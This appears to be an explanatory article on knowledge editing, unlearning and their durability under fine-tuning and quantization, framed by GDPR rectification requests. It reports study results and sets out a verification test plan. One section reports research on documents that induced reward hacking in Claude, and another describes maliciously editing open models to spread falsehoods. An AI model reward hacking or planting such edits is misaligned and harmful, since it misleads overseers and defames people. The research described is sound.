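In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited models, fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks and then tested the edits again. They covered 254 combinations of model, editing method (MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND), number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The types were full fine-tuning, which can change every weight; LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices; and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. In most runs, they fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions.

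The table shows edit success for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
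| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning an edited model can undo many of the edits. After Llama 2 was edited with AlphaEdit, fine-tuning with LoRA cut edit success from 93.2 to 50.5 percent, and full fine-tuning cut it to 24.4 percent. Far more edits survived in GPT-J, where full fine-tuning hardly affected them. But when GPT-J had 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, fine-tuning with DoRA cut success from 89.8 to 23.6 percent. DoRA also cut the success of MEND's edits on Llama 2 from 71 to 53 percent.

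The subject of the later training may also matter. When researchers made 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and then fine-tuned it, the edits' success rate was 89.9 percent after training on common-sense questions but 75.6 percent after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge.

Averages can hide individual losses, because fine-tuning also makes some failed edits start to work. One edit was supposed to change the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch had been interfering with one another, and that fine-tuning removed some of the interference. To count individual losses, they define a flip ratio:

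$$\text{flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}.$$

Suppose a company makes corrections for ten complainants, and eight of the corrections work. After fine-tuning, three of those eight fail, while the two that had failed begin to work. The success rate falls only from 80 to 70 percent, but the flip ratio, the share of working corrections that later fail, is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The model again gives a wrong answer in three cases that the complainants thought were closed.

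The paper gives flip ratios only for GPT-J. The highest is 25.3 percent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by LoRA. But edit success in that case fell from 89.8 to 50.0 percent, which would require a flip ratio of at least 44 percent if success were defined the same way for both measures. The definitions evidently differ, so the success rates are easier to interpret.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits are fragile

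Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because of how it protects other facts. It restricts each change to directions along which the preserved keys have almost no component. The keys produced by ordinary training text also have little component along those directions, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edit without increasing its training error.

This explains why nothing protects the edit, but not what damages it. In its simplest form, a training step changes the edited matrix by $-\eta\, g k^T$, where $k$ is the key from a training text, $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The output for the edited key $k_*$ then changes by

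$$-\eta\, g\,(k^T k_*),$$

which is zero if the two keys are at right angles. The damage therefore has to come from somewhere else. Some training texts may have keys that overlap with the edited one, or changes in earlier layers may alter the key that the person's name produces. LoRA and the more complicated steps that real training programs take can also affect directions that no training text uses.

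Fine-tuning shifted the models' measured internal activity much more than editing had, and across more layers. The edits that fine-tuning erased had also caused smaller shifts than the edits that lasted.

### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so the losses might not be specific to edits. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this by replacing 50 facts that a model had stated confidently and tracking 100 others that they left unchanged. They filtered the fine-tuning text to remove every passage that shared a keyword with any of these facts.

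All the edits worked at first. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 to follow instructions, 37.4 percent of ROME's edits still worked, compared with 63.4 percent of edits made by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. MALMEN, an editor of the same type as MEND, kept 81.5 percent. The model still gave the right answer for 82 to 83 percent of the pretraining facts. Most of that loss had happened during the editing, and the fine-tuning added little.

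Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining facts last longer because the model learned them from many different wordings and probably stores them across many layers. ROME changes one layer and starts from a single sentence pattern.

Leaving the edited layer out of fine-tuning helped edits survive in one experiment. The researchers edited layer 1 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth, and the edited facts lasted as well as the pretraining facts. But freezing layers makes it harder for the model to learn its new task, and after enough edits in different layers there would be none left to train. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would also have to know which layers to leave alone. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer, but their comparison appears to mix figures from two models.

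When later training erased an edit, the original answer usually did not return. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2 percent after the edit. During later training, it fell to 29.7 percent less than halfway through the first pass over the text and to 4.9 percent early in the second. "Intel" became the most probable answer, and the original answer, "Microsoft", never returned to the top three. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

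If the correction to Schrems's birthday wore off, ChatGPT might give a date that is neither the original error nor the correct one. Cheng and colleagues tried to edit a model to give Priyankara Wickramasinghe's birthday as 12 May 1977, but the model answered "1 May 1977" both before and after fine-tuning, perhaps because 1 May is Labour Day.

Most of these edits replaced a truth with a falsehood, while Schrems wants the reverse. Later training might reinforce a true date if the new text includes that date, but neither study tested this. Fine-tuning can still erase a true edit, as it did with one that linked a family of lichens to the order Lecanorales.

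Later fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models treated with the unlearning methods NPO or RMU gradually recovered hazardous knowledge when fine-tuned on school mathematics or news classification. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recoveries largely to similarity in sentence structure between the new training data and the forgotten text. If so, training a model on other people's biographies, with sentences like "she was born on", could restore a birthday it had supposedly forgotten.

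A forgotten fact can also return because the model infers it from other facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested models of linked facts in a database and found that even a model retrained without a fact recovered it after a later update. A fair test would therefore give the corrected model and the retrained one the same further training before comparing them.

### What compression does

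Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. They often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization, to save memory and computing time. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) describes compression as nearly universal among models in use.

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so many slightly different weights become identical. With $N$ bits, a simple method rounds each weight in a block to a multiple of

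$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max |w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the block. Suppose that weight is 200. With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning had changed a weight from 3 to 9, rounding would cancel the change. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.56, so 3 becomes 3.125, 9 becomes 9.375 and the change survives.

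Unlearning usually changes weights by much less than the step between adjacent values in 4-bit rounding. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) made Llama 2 unlearn news articles and measured an average weight change of 0.00003, while the 4-bit step was about 0.27. A change of that size would push only about one weight in 9,000 over a rounding boundary. They found that more than 99.9 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. Methods that choose a separate step for each small block of weights round more finely and should preserve somewhat more of the change.

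The effect first drew attention in 2024 through *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, which a different group had developed, on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When these methods were combined with measures to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit compression, they retained 83 percent. Compression to 8 bits made little difference.

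Later experiments have not always found this. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) set out to solve the problem in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, but their baseline tests on the same two text collections show little of it. In the 2024 study, 4-bit compression raised the score for reproducing the Harry Potter novels from 13 to 76 out of 100 with one version of gradient ascent. In the 2026 study, the score stayed at zero, while the model's knowledge of related material it was supposed to keep got worse. The two groups may have tuned the method differently. When Abitante and colleagues used LoRA for unlearning, which allows larger changes to the weights, the model also stopped answering questions about the novels and still couldn't answer them after 4-bit compression.

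Two other papers, *KUDA* (2026) and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), also found no consistent recovery at 4 bits with the methods they tested. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that the news articles returned modestly and the novels not at all. For private information, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how answers were drawn from the model affected recovery far more than compression did. It seems, then, that compression can undo unlearning but often doesn't, and that a result for one unlearning method is weak evidence about another.

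Compression can also weaken knowledge edits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3. With a 4-bit compression method called AWQ, the better order was to compress first, and edit success was then between 93 and 100 percent, depending on the editing method. With GPTQ, another 4-bit method, it was better to edit first, and success was between 58 and 84 percent. A company therefore can't rely on a general rule about whether to make a correction before or after compression.

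Testing a compressed model with only the original question may not reveal damage to the correction. *CACHE-UK* (2026) reports that, at 4 bits, models edited with existing methods almost always gave the new answer to the original question but gave it for only 12 to 22 percent of reworded questions.

Obscure facts are especially likely to be lost when a model is compressed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examined models whose internal activity had been rounded to 4 bits. The first facts to disappear were those that few models knew. Compression could therefore erase a little-known person's correct birthday, but it might also erase a false claim the model had learned about them.

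### Whether synthetic documents last longer

If Wen and Zhang are right about why pretraining facts last, corrections made with synthetic documents should last longer than ROME edits, because the documents state a claim in many different ways. There is little direct evidence on this. Anthropic's summary of the work by Slocum and colleagues lists three kinds of test for implanted beliefs, none of which involves later training.

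The closest experiment, by another group at Anthropic, tested a behavior rather than a fact. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored. This raised the rate of such behavior in one model from 4.1 to 7.2 percent. After they gave the model realistic chatbot training, some effects remained but were much weaker, and the increases in the most harmful behaviors mostly disappeared.

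A second set of documents described Claude as never exploiting such flaws. The resulting improvement survived reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, but did not survive training on example conversations. A corrected fact might last longer, since chatbot training directly shapes behavior but seldom involves specific facts such as one man's birthday.

The documents could also have a hidden effect that appeared later. After one kind of training, the models rarely reasoned about how to maximize their scores. But when the researchers put them in an environment that rewarded cheating, the models trained on the first set of documents reasoned this way much more than the others.

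Another team reported a more lasting effect in a comment on Apollo Research's post *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. They wrote that Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-weight model, still acted on what it had learned from synthetic documents after further supervised training, but they gave no figures.

### When a new model replaces the old one

An edit to a model's weights has no effect on a successor trained from scratch. The developer could not copy a ROME edit to the new model, because ROME calculates each edit for the key (an activation vector) that a name produces in one layer of one model. The same name produces a different key in the new model. The developer would have to keep a list of its corrections, then make and test each one again.

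If the source texts still give the wrong birthday for Schrems, a successor model can learn it from them just as the old model did. OpenAI could prevent this by correcting the texts, and could also add to the training data any synthetic documents it had written for the old model. Filtering Schrems's personal data out of future training, as OpenAI promised to do for the Dutch complainant, could remove the correct date too.

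Holmen has a different problem, because newspapers have now printed the murder story to deny it. *Negation Neglect* warns that models can fail to learn negations from training text. A successor trained on those articles might therefore come to believe that Holmen killed his sons, even though every article denied it. Removing the articles from the training data would not stop a successor from generating a false story of its own, so OpenAI would also have to repeat any training that had taught the old model to say when it lacks information.

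Corrections stored outside the weights are easier to carry over to a new model. OpenAI could reuse an output filter or an external memory unchanged, but would still need to test it with the new model, which might make different errors.

### Copies that the developer no longer controls

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version later, but they cannot change copies people have already downloaded or make anyone install the new version. The legal duty to notify recipients is of little use if the developer doesn't know who they are.

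A developer could publish the correction as a list of changes to the weights. Anyone with an exact copy of the model could add these changes to get the corrected version. But if someone had fine-tuned their copy, Schrems's name might produce a different key, and the edit might not work. Someone who had only a 4-bit copy would probably need the original weights to apply the correction properly, and would then have to compress the model again. All of them would also have to test the result.

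A company that runs the model on its own servers has more control. Cheng and colleagues note that companies often keep one shared base model and add a small LoRA module for each customer or task. A correction to the base model would reach every customer at once, but the company would have to check that it still worked with each module.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that an edit that survives fine-tuning can be dangerous, because some edits insert falsehoods. Someone could download an open model, edit it to call Holmen a murderer and publish the result. Anyone who fine-tuned that version for another purpose might unknowingly pass on the accusation.

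## What else a correction changes

An edit can make a model give the right birthday for Schrems however the question is worded, and can survive later training, but still leave the model worse at other things. The model might now give his birthday for another Austrian lawyer, make mistakes about Austrian history, or fail at arithmetic.

The usual measure of such side effects is locality, the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. Let $f_0(x)$ be the original model's answer to a question $x$, and $f_t(x)$ the answer after $t$ edits. For $m$ questions that the edits should not affect,

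$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_j)=f_0(x_j)\right].$$

This formula gives the edited model credit for matching the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the original model gave the wrong date for a battle, the edited model has to give the same wrong date to score.

The result also depends on which questions are asked. An edit can damage facts close to the corrected one (about relatives, namesakes or the same person), unrelated facts, or general abilities such as reasoning. Many locality questions test only unrelated facts. In the ZsRE test set, for example, an edit about the date of Air France Flight 447 comes with a question about where the seventh game of the World Series takes place. To test the edit about Holmen, a question about one of his sons would be more useful.

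### Other facts about the same person

Methods that attach a new fact to a person's name put other facts about that person at particular risk. Because words after a name don't affect its key, an edit for "Max Schrems was born on" applies in full to "Max Schrems works as", and AlphaEdit's projection cannot separate the two prompts. His profession is safe only if the new value happens not to change it. Namesakes are at less risk because their keys only partly overlap with his.

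Ren and colleagues give an example of an edit that produced a new falsehood about the same person. They edited a reasoning model to give William Walker Scranton as the name of Kanye West's child. When they asked for the child's name, the model falsely answered that West had played a character called William Walker in the film *The Pursuit of Happyness*. They chose this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common that failure is.

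Complicated corrections seem to do more damage. The researchers also edited whole events. They used a language model to split each event into separate facts, then edited those facts one after another. The murder story about Holmen is an event of this kind. Before any edits, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 56.7 percent of the questions that the edits should not have affected. After the edits for a single event, it correctly answered 40.6 percent with AlphaEdit and 23.4 percent with ROME. After the whole series of events, it correctly answered 20 percent with AlphaEdit and none with ROME.

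Edits may not always damage nearby facts more than distant ones. In tests by Jung and colleagues, AlphaEdit's locality after a series of edits was 38 percent on ZsRE, 53 percent on CounterFact and 29 percent on RIPE, a set designed to test effects on related facts. CounterFact's locality questions usually concern similar subjects, yet AlphaEdit scored highest on it. The comparison is rough because the edits also differ between the sets. LightEdit, which stores corrections in an external memory, scored at least 97.8 percent on all three.

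### How a small change can be a large one

Ren and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why a small edit in one layer might disturb unrelated answers. They compare the size of the edit's effect with the layer's normal activity in each direction.

Run $n$ ordinary texts through the model, record the vector that one layer produces for each, and subtract the average. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a number $\sigma_k$ that measures how much the vectors vary along it. The typical size of the activity in direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the layer's output by $c_k$ in that direction, the shift relative to normal activity is

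$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

When $R_k$ is above 1, the edit moves the output further in that direction than ordinary text typically does.

In layer 15 of Llama 3.1, the largest $\sigma$ is 504.9 and the smallest is 0.00012. Assume for simplicity that $n$ is 10,000 and that an edit shifts the output by 0.001 in both directions. In the strongest direction,

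$$R = \frac{100 \times 0.001}{504.9} \approx 0.0002,$$

and in the weakest,

$$R = \frac{100 \times 0.001}{0.00012} \approx 830.$$

The same shift is negligible in one direction and hundreds of times the normal activity in the other. (The researchers used 100,000 texts, which would make both results about three times larger.)

The theorem is little more than this division by a very small number. It does not show that the weakest directions affect the model's answers. If later layers make almost no use of a direction, multiplying its effect by 830 still leaves almost no effect. The researchers say they don't assume that these directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate there. They call a large $R$ a structural risk and describe the theory as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

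Their measurements only partly support it. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R$ was above 1 in more than 99.9 percent of directions in most of the layers they measured in Llama 3.1. However, the average shift in layer 30 was 9.00 with all three editors, even though they change the weights in different ways, and the averages in layers 10 to 25 also agree to two decimal places. In layer 31 the shift was only 0.53 with ROME and 0.05 or less with the other two. A large disturbance in layer 30 should carry over into the next layer, so some of the measured shift may not come from the edits.

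The researchers also checked whether a larger $R$ went with worse results as edits accumulated. For edit success, the rank correlation was −0.96 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME, but only −0.20 with AlphaEdit, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strong correlations don't show that a large $R$ causes failure, because any quantity that grows with the number of edits would correlate with failures that do too.

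In the worst case, every edit pushes the output the same way and $R$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the pushes were random, they would partly cancel, and 1,000 edits would multiply $R$ by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The behavior is more complicated than either case because the directions themselves move. The researchers compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 before and after ROME edits, using a score that is 1 when the directions line up. The score was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.97 after 1,000. These scores are better evidence than the values of $R$, since the model's answers deteriorated at about the point where the score fell.

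### From one edit to a thousand

The table shows edit success on ZsRE as Ren and colleagues added edits to Llama 3.1 one after another. The model wrote its own answers, and a second model graded them.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
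| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MEMIT's results are perhaps the most worrying for a provider because the model collapsed with so little warning. A test after 500 edits would have found a small decline, but by 1,000 edits the model no longer answered any of the questions correctly. Earlier studies cited by the researchers had already described gradual forgetting followed by catastrophic forgetting, and linked ROME's sudden collapses to single, excessively large changes. ROME's formula divides by a number that depends on the edited key, so the change to the weights can be enormous when that number is close to zero.

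Editing also reduced accuracy on unrelated facts. Llama 3.1 answered 14.3 percent of ZsRE's unrelated questions correctly before editing and 8.4 percent after the full series of AlphaEdit edits. On a second set, with edits about popular subjects, accuracy fell from 30.2 to 1.3 percent. ROME, MEMIT and MEND reduced it to zero on both sets.

These scores count correct answers, not unchanged ones as the locality formula does. The researchers also checked for unchanged answers. The edited model gave exactly the same text as before for 20.7 percent of questions after one AlphaEdit edit and 1.3 percent after the series. With ROME, the figures were 2.8 percent and zero. This measure is very strict because it counts a harmless rewording as a change.

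To test general abilities, they edited their reasoning version of Llama. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 53.5 percent before editing, 50.7 percent after 10 ROME edits, and zero after 100. With MEND, the average fell to zero within 10 edits. Scores on science and general knowledge tests followed the same pattern.

After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the model's average mathematics score was almost unchanged, at 53.1 percent. But a series of AlphaEdit edits to the same model reduced the share of unrelated questions it answered correctly from 15.5 to 8 percent. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed this decline.

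AlphaEdit's resilience also depends on the model and the settings. A separate test used two values of a setting that limits the size of the changes. On Llama 3.1, edit success after the full series was 66.7 percent with one value and 37.2 percent with the other. On Llama 2 and Mistral, another open model, it was close to zero with both.

### A retrieval system that did better

Ren and colleagues compared these editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple external memory of corrections. After the full ZsRE series on Llama 3.1, SCR scored 84.4 percent on edit success and 75.6 percent on paraphrase success, about 15 and 20 percentage points higher than AlphaEdit. On questions about aliases, consequences and reversed facts, it scored 46.4 percent, more than five times AlphaEdit's score. SCR had a higher average score than every weight-editing method on every model and test set.

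SCR's advantage was less consistent for single edits. Qwen3-14B gave the new answer to 68.5 percent of the original questions with ROME and 49.3 percent with SCR, though SCR was still ahead on reworded questions. The case for editing weights is therefore strongest when a provider has only one correction to make, but few providers will be in that position.

Retrieval had side effects too. With Llama 2 and the set about popular subjects, SCR reduced the share of unrelated questions answered correctly from 29.7 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because it put irrelevant corrections before the questions. Deleting the stored text easily reverses this damage and restores the original model. SCR also roughly doubled the time per answer, from 0.83 to 1.75 seconds with 1,000 stored corrections, whereas AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds to make each edit and then added no delay.

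Adding retrieval to an edited model did not beat retrieval alone over the full series of edits. AlphaEdit with SCR had 81.9 percent edit success, slightly below the 84.4 percent for SCR alone, and scored only 26.8 percent on aliases, consequences and reversed facts. ROME with SCR scored 84 percent after 10 edits and zero after 100, because by then the model could no longer write a sensible answer, even with the correction placed in front of the question.

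### Editors built for long series

Newer editors try to prevent this decline. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, choose the layers separately for each fact, preferring those whose activity depends strongly on the model's output and weakly on its input. They then restrict the change to directions that the layer's weight matrix $W$ currently maps to zero. If $\Delta$ is the change, it has to satisfy

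$$W\Delta^T = 0.$$

AlphaEdit finds its safe directions by running a large sample of Wikipedia text through the model. This took an estimated 56 hours on one graphics processor for all the layers of Llama 3. LOKI needs no such sample, on the reasoning that each training step changes $W$ only along the keys in the training text. If the weights started near zero, a direction that no training key used should still map to zero.

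However, $W$ may map a direction to zero even though old keys use it, and an edit there would change the output for those keys. The restriction therefore gives incomplete protection, but it helps in practice. When Eskandar and colleagues removed it, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 88 to 49 percent.

They also tested LOKI on corrections to biographies, which are much closer to what Schrems and Holmen want. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, had written Wikipedia-style biographies containing false sentences, and each edit taught the tested model the corresponding sentence from the real Wikipedia article. The table gives locality on Llama 3.

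| Editor | ZsRE, 1 edit | ZsRE, 100 | ZsRE, 1,000 | Biographies, 1 edit | Biographies, 100 | Biographies, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI | 99% | 96% | 88% | 98% | 94% | 85% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 65% | 100% | 96% | 5% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 5% |
| ROME | 96% | 2% | 2% | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| GRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High locality alone doesn't show that an editor works, since an editor that does nothing would score 100 percent. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added component, gave the new answer to only 37 percent of reworded questions after 1,000 ZsRE edits. LOKI gave it to 87 percent and had an edit success rate of 91 percent.

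AlphaEdit's collapse on biographies came late. After 100 corrections the model was nearly intact, but after 600 only 5 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged. It had also lost the corrections. The researchers measured how well the model retained them by perplexity, which is 1 if the model gives every token of the correct sentence a probability of 100 percent and rises as the probabilities fall. AlphaEdit's perplexity rose from 5 to about 9,000, while LOKI's stayed below 1.2. On Mistral, though, AlphaEdit left 87 percent of answers to unrelated questions unchanged after 600 corrections, the same as LOKI.

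The comparison may overstate LOKI's advantage. Its developers searched for good settings on each test set's training data but mostly used standard settings for the other editors. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, they used the value that had done worse over a long series of edits in experiments by Ren and colleagues. Even so, LOKI was not always better. After 75 edits to GPT-J about newly prominent subjects, its locality was 81 percent, compared with 97 percent for AlphaEdit. The developers did not test reasoning or other general abilities.

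The two studies also differ on how much harm a single edit does. Eskandar and colleagues found that one ROME edit left 96 percent of unrelated answers unchanged, while Ren and colleagues found only 2.8 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from scoring. Ren's group required the whole generated text to match, while the scores in Eskandar's LOKI study vary less than all-or-nothing marking would allow, which suggests partial credit for matching tokens. On ZsRE, MEMIT still worked after 500 edits in one study but had failed by 100 in the other. A provider therefore can't rely on a published table for a safe number of edits.

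Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame the decline on the practice of adding one change after another to the weights. The additions increase the matrix's overall size, or norm, and its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Their editor, MOSE, instead multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which satisfies $Q^TQ = I$. The norm then stays the same:

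$$\|QW\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^TQ^TQW) = \operatorname{tr}(W^TW) = \|W\|^2.$$

The condition number doesn't change. The paper reports that its method improves editing performance by 12.08 percent over existing methods, and that the edited models keep 95.73 percent of their general abilities on four other tasks.

But a stable matrix can still produce the wrong outputs. If $Q$ is $-I$, for example, it flips the sign of every output of the layer without changing the norm or the condition number. MOSE avoids this by choosing the $Q$ that best balances the new facts against a sample of old ones, so it too protects old knowledge only as far as the sample represents it.

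### Side effects of unlearning and synthetic documents

Unlearning can remove neighbouring knowledge because the training text contains more than the unwanted claim. If OpenAI applied gradient ascent to the sentence "The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems was born on" followed by the wrong date, it would make "Austrian" and "lawyer" less probable too, unless it restricted the training to the date. Developers usually add ordinary training on facts the model should keep, but this may not be enough. For example, when Lee and colleagues used RMU to remove multiplication and division, it also damaged addition and subtraction.

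Synthetic documents have a different side effect. The model may bring up the implanted topic unasked, as it did with the drug Relyvrio. Locality tests with short factual questions can miss this. A model could name every capital city correctly and still mention Holmen when a user asks for advice about raising three sons. To detect this, a developer would have to generate many open-ended conversations about fathers, Trondheim and crime before and after the correction, and compare how often Holmen's name appears.

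### A provider with many complainants

Google received three million removal requests in five years, or about 1,600 a day. Chatbot makers may never receive that many, but at that rate a provider would pass the longest series of edits in the LOKI experiments within a day. The computing time would be manageable, since LOKI takes about 18 seconds per edit. Accumulated damage to the model is the greater problem, because nobody has shown that these editors keep a model intact over hundreds of thousands of edits.

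A provider could avoid editing an already edited model by keeping an unedited copy and a list of all corrections. Each month, it could apply the whole list to the unedited copy in one batch with an editor such as MEMIT. This should stop damage from one month's edits carrying over into the next, but the batch would keep growing, and corrections within it can interfere with one another. The provider would have to retest every correction each time, including those from complaints it had closed long ago.

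For most requests, the results favor storing the correction outside the weights. The provider could reserve weight edits for the few serious cases where the model must not repeat the false claim even when retrieval is off. After each edit, it would still need to check the model's answers about people who never complained. If correcting Schrems's birthday gives another lawyer the wrong one, that lawyer has the same right to rectification.

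## What it would take to verify a correction

Suppose OpenAI tells Holmen that it has corrected the false statement about him. This could mean that ChatGPT no longer produces the statement, that the statement is no longer encoded in the model, or that the company has carried out a stated procedure, such as deleting certain pages and retraining. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one can be true while the others are false.

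| What the company certifies | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not produce the false claim | A large sample of answers | The product as users get it |
| The model does not hold the false claim | Probes, relearning tests and a comparison model | The weights |
| The company carried out a stated procedure | Training data, code and logs, or a cryptographic proof | The company's records and computers |

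Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* for certifying outputs. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but is guaranteed not to reveal it than a model that never trained on the data but might reveal private information anyway.

Their definition starts with a rule that marks each answer as acceptable or not. The model must give acceptable answers to at least a share $1-\alpha$ of ordinary questions and avoid the unwanted answer for at least a share $\beta$ of questions about what it was supposed to forget. The first requirement stops a company from passing by making ChatGPT refuse every question that mentions Trondheim. Any method counts, whether a filter or a change to the weights.

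One objection is that the GDPR regulates the processing of data as well as what a model produces. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that people want unlearning for other reasons too, and that researchers should work separately on protecting the weights. This reply largely concedes the objection. A good test of outputs can show that users are unlikely to read the murder story, but it can't show that OpenAI has stopped processing false data about Holmen.

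### A test for the Holmen statement

The tester first has to decide which answers count as failures. Any answer that states or implies that Holmen committed a crime should count, not only those that say he murdered his sons, because his own searches produced several different false stories. Suppose a model accuses him of a crime in 5 percent of its answers, with the accusations spread evenly over 50 crimes. In 300 answers, a tester who looks for only one of these crimes has a 26 percent chance of finding it, while a tester who looks for any crime is almost certain to find one. For Schrems, every birth date except the right one should count as a failure.

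Some answers are harder to classify, so the tester should decide in advance how to grade them. An answer that says a chatbot once invented a murder story about Holmen is accurate and should pass, even if he would rather ChatGPT not mention it. An answer that says "some sources" link him to a crime should fail. An answer about a real criminal with a similar name should also fail if readers would think it was about Holmen.

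The next step is to choose the questions and the conditions under which to ask them.

| Part of the test | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen? | Employers and neighbors would type this |
| Reworded questions | What is Arve Holmen from Trondheim known for? | A correction may depend on the wording |
| Other languages | The same questions in Norwegian and German | A correction made in English may not carry over |
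| Indirect task | Rank four applicants for a job coaching children, one of them Holmen | The claim can affect a decision without being mentioned |
| Web search on and off | Every question both ways | Search can mask a claim in the weights, or find an article that repeats it |
| Long conversation | Twenty questions about his family and Norwegian crime, then one about him | Earlier text affects the answer |
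| Repeated sampling | Every question many times, each time in a new conversation | The same question can get different answers |

The indirect task needs its own rule, because a model can rank Holmen last without mentioning a crime. The tester could run the task many times with the same applications but different names, and check whether an application ranks lower under the name Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

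Repeated sampling matters because researchers often test unlearning with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that unlearning could look successful under greedy decoding even though ordinary sampling recovered most of the information.

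In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how this risk grows with the number of attempts. They asked versions of a small Llama model about the invented authors in TOFU and drew 200 answers to each question. From these they estimated how often at least one of $k$ answers would reveal the fact the model was supposed to have forgotten.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
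|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The LoUK method seems to have worked very well when the model was sampled once per question. When it was sampled 128 times, the fact came out about as often as it did from the model that never learned it. RULE, a method introduced in the same study, did much better. During unlearning, it repeatedly samples the model and adds any revealing answers to the texts the model has to forget.

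The sampling settings also matter. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a certain total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this total low, asking more times hardly increased the risk. OpenAI would therefore have to test with the settings ChatGPT uses.

### How many answers are enough

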